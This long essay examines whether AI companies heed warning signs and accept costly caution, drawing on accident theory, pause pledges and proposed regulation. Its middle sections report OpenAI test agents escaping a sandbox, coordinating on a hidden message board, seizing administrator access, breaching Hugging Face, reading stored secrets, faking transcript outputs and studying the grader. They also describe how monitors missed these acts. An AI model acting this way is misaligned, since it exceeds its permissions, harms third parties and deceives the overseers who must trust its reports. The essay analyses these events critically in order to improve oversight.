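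Yeni Şafak also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so if that share applied to it, new models would have earned about $4.5 billion a month. Suppose a month's delay in releasing a model lost the company a tenth of that, or $450 million. In the earlier example, halving the risk of a catastrophe was worth $500 million a year to the company and $25 billion to society. A one-month delay that achieved this would barely be worth it financially for the company, and a two-month delay would lose it money.

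The 80% figure probably exaggerates the pressure. Customers move to the newest model when it appears, but many would have kept paying for the old one if the new one had been late. How many would have left depends on what rivals offered in the meantime. A month's delay might cost a developer almost nothing if every rival also waited, but a great deal if none did.

Anthropic also warns that a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules for the whole industry. This gives a developer a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to take precautions alone, which would cost it sales without protecting it from a rival's accident. A legal minimum for every company would serve such a developer better, if it thought the others would have to obey.

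## Whether companies recognise their own warning signs

Even a company with every reason to be careful can fail to notice when something is going wrong. Sociologists have studied for decades why organisations full of skilled, well-meaning people miss the signs of a coming disaster, and they disagree about how much improving management can help.

### Three theories of accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make accidents inevitable, though not necessarily frequent. He was worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. Twenty parts can interact in 190 pairs and two hundred parts in 19,900, so nobody can check every combination. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

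Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. A misleading reading on another instrument then led them to cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can fail.

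The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found damage to such seals in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but they analysed it and judged the safety margin large enough, and flights continued. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

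The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather. They couldn't give NASA firm numbers to support their worry, and their own managers overruled them. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument. Vaughan calls this last problem structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides up its work stops anyone from seeing the whole pattern.

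Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work rarely fail. On American aircraft carriers they found crews who treated small errors as signs of bigger trouble and let the person who knew most make the decision, whatever their rank. In one well-known story, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. His officers diverted the planes that were in the air and held a ceremony the next day to commend him.

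The table shows what each theory predicts for an AI company.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, even at careful companies, and some safeguards create new dangers | Serious incidents happen only at careless companies |
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff see the signs early, find a reason to accept them and carry on | Nobody saw anything, or staff stopped work at the first sign |
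| High-reliability organisations | Companies that welcome bad news and let junior staff stop work catch trouble early | Such companies do no better than the rest |

More than one of these theories could be right about the same company. But the carriers' crews had the advantage of practising much the same job for years, while an AI developer's staff have to handle a more capable model every few months.

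### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and soon published an account of what had gone wrong.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and launched the update, and it later admitted that this was the wrong decision. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured it.

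This closely resembles the argument before the Challenger launch, when people with a vague but correct worry lost to people who wanted figures. The episode also gives Perrow some support. OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

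OpenAI promised to block future launches based on such impressions, even when the metrics looked good. That was the right lesson for products, but the next case mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to launch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it relied on a closed environment to contain them. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence of events:

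| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Started leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | Around this time, one team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Traced a security alert to the tests and let them continue |
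| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Discovered the intrusion, then blocked some routes and rebuilt the store |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
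| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and linked the agents to the break-in |

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's systems.

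Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

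OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble about 46 days before the break-in. The June alert gave them another chance to act two weeks before it, and the July intrusion gave them a third chance six days before it. An alert led OpenAI to stop the agents 11 days after they got back on the internet. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack without knowing whose agents they were. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

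Perrow's theory explains much of how this happened. OpenAI used the software store partly so that models wouldn't have to contact outside sites directly, but the models got out through it. The agents shared a password, some of their tasks were impossible, and their training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round obstacles. None of these faults would have been enough to cause this by itself.

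The accident was foreseeable. In May, agents in unrelated training had already reached the internet and used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. If anyone had put the May and June observations together, the July attack would have been much less of a surprise.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why nobody recognised the warning signs. The leaders who handled the intrusion on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although another team had seen agents using one in May. This is a clear case of structural secrecy. Normalisation is harder to prove, because the staff who let the tests continue in June may have come to accept such behaviour as normal for a hacking test, or they may not have known what their colleagues had seen.

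Responders can also get into the habit of dismissing alerts because doing so is usually right. If one alert in 500 is the start of something serious, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99.8% of the time, and each week without an incident will make the next alert easier to dismiss.

### Where the two reports differ

There are two main accounts of the incident, one of which is a joint report by METR and Redwood. According to both, an internal research model caused most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. Both also attribute the incident to impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

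The test scores may have contained another warning. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into as intended. Yet only 22% of the tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. If both figures are right, models had received credit for at least 70 tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, presumably by finding another way.

The two reports explain the agents' motives differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers they had obtained improperly. It made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI describes this reasoning too, so the reports differ partly in emphasis, but the difference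 affects the remedy. A company can stop agents from stealing answers by hiding the answers better, but agents that study how people check their work are a threat to every test.

The reports also seem to differ on concealment. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, though the two reports may be describing different logs. The fakes they found were all small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They had too much to read in their six days on site, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

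The largest gap in the evidence is how OpenAI's staff reasoned. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards, its response or the earlier incidents in training, so nearly everything the public knows about the missed signs comes from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the new details of the attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. Vaughan could explain the Challenger decision because a presidential commission had taken testimony and NASA's records were open to her, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet do the same for the June alert.

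### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests involved dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest break-in about three months or more after it happened. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement may have prompted other companies to check their own records.

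Anthropic misconfigured its tests. A company that makes this mistake thinks it is still protected, whereas a company that switches off a safeguard on purpose knows it needs some other protection.

A setting that stays wrong for months shows more about an organisation than a single mistake, which shows very little because everybody makes them. Suppose staff check a barrier every week and have a 50% chance of noticing that it is open. The chance that they miss it 13 weeks in a row is about 1 in 8,000. Even if each check had only a 10% chance of finding the fault, they would probably find it within that time. If a barrier stays open that long, either nobody is checking it or the checks hardly work.

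These breaches make it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's culture alone. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. Perrow would expect similar accidents wherever companies use similar technology. A high-reliability researcher could answer that none of these companies is yet run like an aircraft carrier, so the breaches don't show that good management would fail to prevent such accidents.

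### What employees say about their executives

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Several employees of frontier developers said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared they would put profit ahead of safety. Some insiders thought the most advanced models could still be made safe, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones.

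Axios didn't name these people, so readers can't tell how senior they are, what they have seen or whether they have a grievance. They may have good reasons to stay anonymous, since they could lose their jobs for speaking openly. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills found only one or two unhappy employees, but it doesn't show what most staff think.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In Axios's report, neither spokesperson addressed the complaint that executives are out of touch.

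The people in the video testimonies that Reuters reported in September gave their names. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded", according to The Jerusalem Post. Rosie Campbell, the former policy researcher, said that OpenAI had become more siloed before she left in 2024, and she thought that constant reorganisation at some companies made the dangers worse. Her complaint is about structural secrecy, and two years after she left, one OpenAI team failed to learn what another had seen.

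David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argued in *The Atlantic* that the company relies on trial and error, and that this guarantees periodic failures, which will grow as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to plan for human error as nuclear power stations and busy airports do. But CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* reports him saying that in three and a half years at OpenAI he met no colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

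OpenAI told reporters that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring and holding models back when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Mint also notes that the company recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. A company has to protect its secrets, but if employees think the researchers were dismissed for raising concerns, they will report fewer problems.

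Robinson's experience of 12 major launches makes him a better witness than most, though people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of employees. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* complicates his comparison with aviation by pointing out that airlines and power stations learned their careful habits from disasters, some of which killed many people.

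### The case that companies are learning

The incidents of 2026 did limited damage. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack affected none of its customers' data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

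OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards on purpose. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround its released products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than a factor of 100. The incident is therefore poor evidence that ordinary customers were in danger. But because OpenAI knew the safeguards were off, it had more reason to watch the agents closely, and its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running on those tests.

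OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it made the connection, and brought in outside investigators. It has also paused some training and made substantial safety changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule could have changed the decision in June. It is also close to practice on an aircraft carrier, where people stop first and investigate afterwards.

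There is some evidence that the new monitoring works. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured system. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* describes what appears to be the same September incident and adds that an automatic shutdown should have stopped the model but didn't. OpenAI had become better at noticing trouble, but it hadn't made sure that the shutdown worked.

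OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitors running. The monitors raised the alarm about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that no independent party has published a check of this result. OpenAI had tuned its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour in this incident, so a good result is unsurprising. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first reached the internet three days before the break-in, so the replay seems to count the escape from a later point.

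In July, OpenAI blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about, but the agents were back online within about a day of the tests restarting. The danger can grow even if a company learns from every accident. If each repair halves the chance of a serious failure, but the next model could do three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

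### How to tell learning from luck

The best evidence that companies are learning from accidents would be that they catch new kinds of problems quickly. Catching a repeat of an earlier accident is weaker evidence, because a monitor built after the first one can easily detect it. A company is also doing much better if its own staff discover most breaches before anyone else is affected than if it hears about them from the victims.

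A rising number of reported incidents could be a good sign, because people report more when they start to trust a reporting scheme. American aviation has had a confidential scheme since the 1970s, run by NASA rather than the regulator so that pilots can admit mistakes with less fear of punishment. If AI companies are learning from their warning signs, they should report many more near misses for a while, with fewer of them serious. If they are getting used to the signs instead, the same minor fault will keep recurring with the same reassuring explanation.

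Companies could also publish how often staff stop work over false alarms. Suppose that stopping a test costs $1 million and failing to stop a serious breach costs $500 million. Staff should then stop the test whenever they think the chance of a breach is above 0.2%, even though as many as 499 of every 500 such stops could be false alarms. If a company has almost no false alarms, it is probably waiting too long to stop tests.

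METR wants independent investigators to trace an incident to its causes, including the training that encouraged the behaviour, and to judge whether the company's fixes would remove those causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It should also include interviews with the staff who handled the early alerts, to find out whether the responders in June knew about the agents seen in May. If they knew and let the tests continue, OpenAI had started to treat escapes as normal. If nobody had told them, OpenAI needs to get warnings to the people who can act on them.

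## Whether companies hold back when caution is costly

A company that recognises a danger still has to decide how much to give up to avoid it. Promises to be careful are easy to make, so the best evidence comes from cases where caution meant losing time, customers or a lead over rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced such cases since 2024, and both have mixed records.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders believed in learning from early release, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) explains, so they could reply that the products were part of the safety plan. Outsiders can judge a written promise to stop more easily than they can tell whether a particular release came from that belief or from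 a wish to beat Google.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

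That may be true, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to stop matters most when others might continue.

There is a case for letting companies revise their frameworks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tests and then improves. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they left open. This is sensible advice, but the reason for a revision also matters. A company learns something about the risk when it finds that a safeguard doesn't work, but when it finds that its rivals won't wait, it learns only what it would lose by being cautious.

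*responsible scaling policy v3*, a first-person account of what the policy was meant to achieve, offers the further defence that commitments needn't be "ironclad" to be useful, because regulators find it easier to require a precaution that many companies already take. This argument works well for precautions such as better security, but less well for a pause, because regulators can't point to a common practice if no company will pause alone.

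Anthropic was nevertheless holding back its best model when it dropped the promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of the company, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. The release date is public, but outsiders have only Amodei's word for the size of the lead and can't tell whether Anthropic had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power. Even so, delaying its best product for four months is a real sacrifice for a company. Anthropic was by then acting more cautiously than its written policy required, which is reassuring only while the same people are in charge and hold the same views.

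### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's clearest acts of restraint came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, so the pause doesn't seem to have given every outside tester more time.

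In September a model in training got onto the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

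It is hard to say how much this cost. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most about seven weeks after customers would have had the shelved model. Outsiders can see that a model is not on sale, but not whether a training cluster is idle. Shelving a release also doesn't stop staff from using the model, so it reduces the risk of misuse by customers more than the risks of internal deployment.

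Both pauses followed security failures, so they are good evidence that OpenAI will pause for at least a few weeks after an incident, but weak evidence that it would pause because of a danger that had not yet caused one.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter shows that many people inside the companies want a way to slow down, but it required no sacrifice from their employers because it didn't commit anyone to use those tools.

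In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to one step immediately, whatever its rivals did. It would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, to check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

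Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," one of its product managers told CNBC. The release is consistent with the essay, which did not propose halting releases, but it also shows how little the company had given up for pacing by then.

OpenAI did match the commitment on evaluators, which is the clearest case of a rival following. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies for this but says neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators may also see important evidence that they can't show to anyone else, as METR's redacted study of Anthropic suggests.

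### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei (2026) announced further steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Press accounts differed on what Anthropic had delayed. A summary attached to Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* described a six-week delay to a release. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* mentioned a delayed release at the top of the article and delayed pretraining further down.

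Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the release pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

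Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The real loss is probably smaller. Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so the January run should use better methods than a November run would have.

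Moving staff may set Anthropic back more in the long run than delaying its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees have already switched to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others are following. If they stay there, Anthropic will have fewer people improving its models long after January.

Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, but index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors weren't worried about the delay.

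Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as caution. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the delay is very probably real, though it may not be the only reason the schedule moved.

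Rivals had little time to respond to Anthropic's delay, but they were not slowing down before it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. A second delay while Google and OpenAI kept launching products would be more convincing evidence of restraint than the first.

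Anthropic's other new step is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to give people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A wait of this kind slows a company down by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days sets the company back by

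w × (1 − 1/g) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 72 days |

The wait therefore slows companies down far more if AI is rapidly improving itself than if each new model helps only a little with research. This is a good feature in a safety rule. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have little reason to object, since the rule would hardly slow anyone down if they are right.

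Anthropic's version has a loophole, however, because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides what counts. Making a model better at following instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. To deal with a similar problem in its own proposals, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety work. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety research would then be giving it to its competitors.

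OpenAI's statement, published the same day, is much less specific. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

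They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. It could be a poor one by itself, since it seems not to have reflected most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### What outside rules would change

If all American companies had to wait equally long, a cautious one would lose ground only to foreign rivals. A law could also cover models that a company uses internally, and outsiders could check whether companies obeyed it.

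Existing laws require only some precautions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Business Standard, none of these laws limits how quickly models can improve themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies also signed a voluntary White House accord in September that provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

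Amodei's proposals go further. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would do the outside testing he had already called for, and the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators, much as some banks have resident supervisors. Besides the 60-to-90-day wait, an agency would set safety standards for each level of capability and could stop companies that didn't meet them.

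thezvi supports much of this but doubts that it would have enough teeth. A company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the letter of the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework written for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Requiring tests also achieves little unless somebody acts on a bad result.

AI Futures Project sets out four ways to slow development by law:

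- The government could order a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models. Companies could still earn money by running their existing ones for customers.
- It could require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish.
- It could let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
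- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors estimate whether each company was below it.

Auditors could check how a company uses its computers much more easily than estimate the risk of extinction. But a limit on computing power treats careful and reckless companies alike, while a limit on risk rewards a company for choosing a slower, safer design. A limit on risk might still permit a lot of danger, because a company that ran the 1% monthly risk in the group's example would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year.

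The main objection to all these rules is that American laws wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and on one index a Chinese model published in November is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. He wants tighter export controls on chips to protect the lead. AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This effect would be much smaller if Chinese researchers can push the frontier forward without American work.

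### The charge that incumbents want protection

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would shut out its competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the company's allies would end up auditing everyone. It also quotes a critic who says sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. Today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A threshold that low would cover companies far behind the frontier, which can least afford the audits.

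Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". If so, Anthropic should have no trouble accepting a higher threshold, such as the 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. Amodei's plan also allows evaluators to come directly from the government, which would address the worry about auditors.

The waiting period is poorly suited to protecting a leading company, because it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones and so restrains the company in front while others catch up. It would help Anthropic if a rival were ahead, but Anthropic can't know who will be leading when a law takes effect, because companies' positions change every few months.

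Anthropic's lobbying is a better reason for suspicion. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that the company promoted in Congress before it leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Two days after the leak was first reported, the company said it would revise the language on state laws, and in his November essay Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum rules that states can build on. Criticism may therefore have changed the company's position. The text that its lobbyists promote next will show whether the change is real.

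Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has thought hard about how to control AI but not about how to control the officials who could switch it off. AI Futures Project accepts that a government could abuse subjective judgements of risk to punish a company it disliked. It considers limits on computing power less open to such abuse because they apply equally to all frontier companies.

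Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled, but that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Amodei's speed limit doesn't yet have a bill or a sponsor. To become law, it would also need the signature of President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

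## Whether mistakes can be corrected in time

Underestimating a risk is tolerable if someone notices the mistake early and can undo it. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, it began restoring the old version within three days. But if a developer underestimated how much a model could help someone make a virus and published the model's weights, it could not undo the release.

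David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee most of its effects. Once the effects are obvious, so many jobs, buildings and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town council in 1900 could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but nobody could have told it much about the smog and suburbs that cars would bring. By 1960 everyone knew about these effects, but a ban would have been much harder because half the town drove to work.

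Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would resolve this dilemma. He advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they could find quickly and fix cheaply. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock take a similar view of AI law, arguing that governments should go to great lengths to keep their options open in case AI transforms society. Scholars of regulation already worry about the "pacing problem", in which a technology changes faster than the laws that govern it.

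A change can be expensive to reverse without being permanent. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Its example is nuclear weapons, which permanently changed how great powers weigh the consequences of war. Most technologies that people later regretted could be reversed at great expense, though many people died or fell ill in the meantime.

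### From introduction to remedy

| Technology | Introduced | Warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | On sale in 1923 | Deaths of refinery workers in 1924, and warnings about exhaust fumes in 1925 | American limits from the 1970s, and an American ban for road vehicles in 1996. The last country stopped selling it in 2021 |
| CFCs | Developed in 1928 | Chemists predicted damage to the ozone layer in 1974 | Montreal Protocol of 1987 |
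| Thalidomide | On sale in West Germany in 1957 | Doctors linked it to birth defects in late 1961 | Withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 |

CFCs fit the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that could burn or poison people. CFCs did neither, so they made refrigerators safer, and nobody in 1928 had reason to think about the ozone layer. The warning came 46 years later, but governments agreed on a remedy 13 years after that. It helped that a small number of companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes. CHE (2013), a presentation on environmental health, cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. Even so, CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and scientists don't expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to close until around the 2060s.

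The warning about leaded petrol came within two years of its introduction, but the remedy took half a century or more. By then refineries, engines and fuel standards all depended on lead, which made it hard to remove.

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it within two weeks of a German doctor's warning, which is about as fast as such corrections happen, but around 10,000 children had already been born with severe defects. The United States largely avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the government, kept asking for more data and refused to approve it. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but the delay gave Americans time to learn from what happened in Europe.

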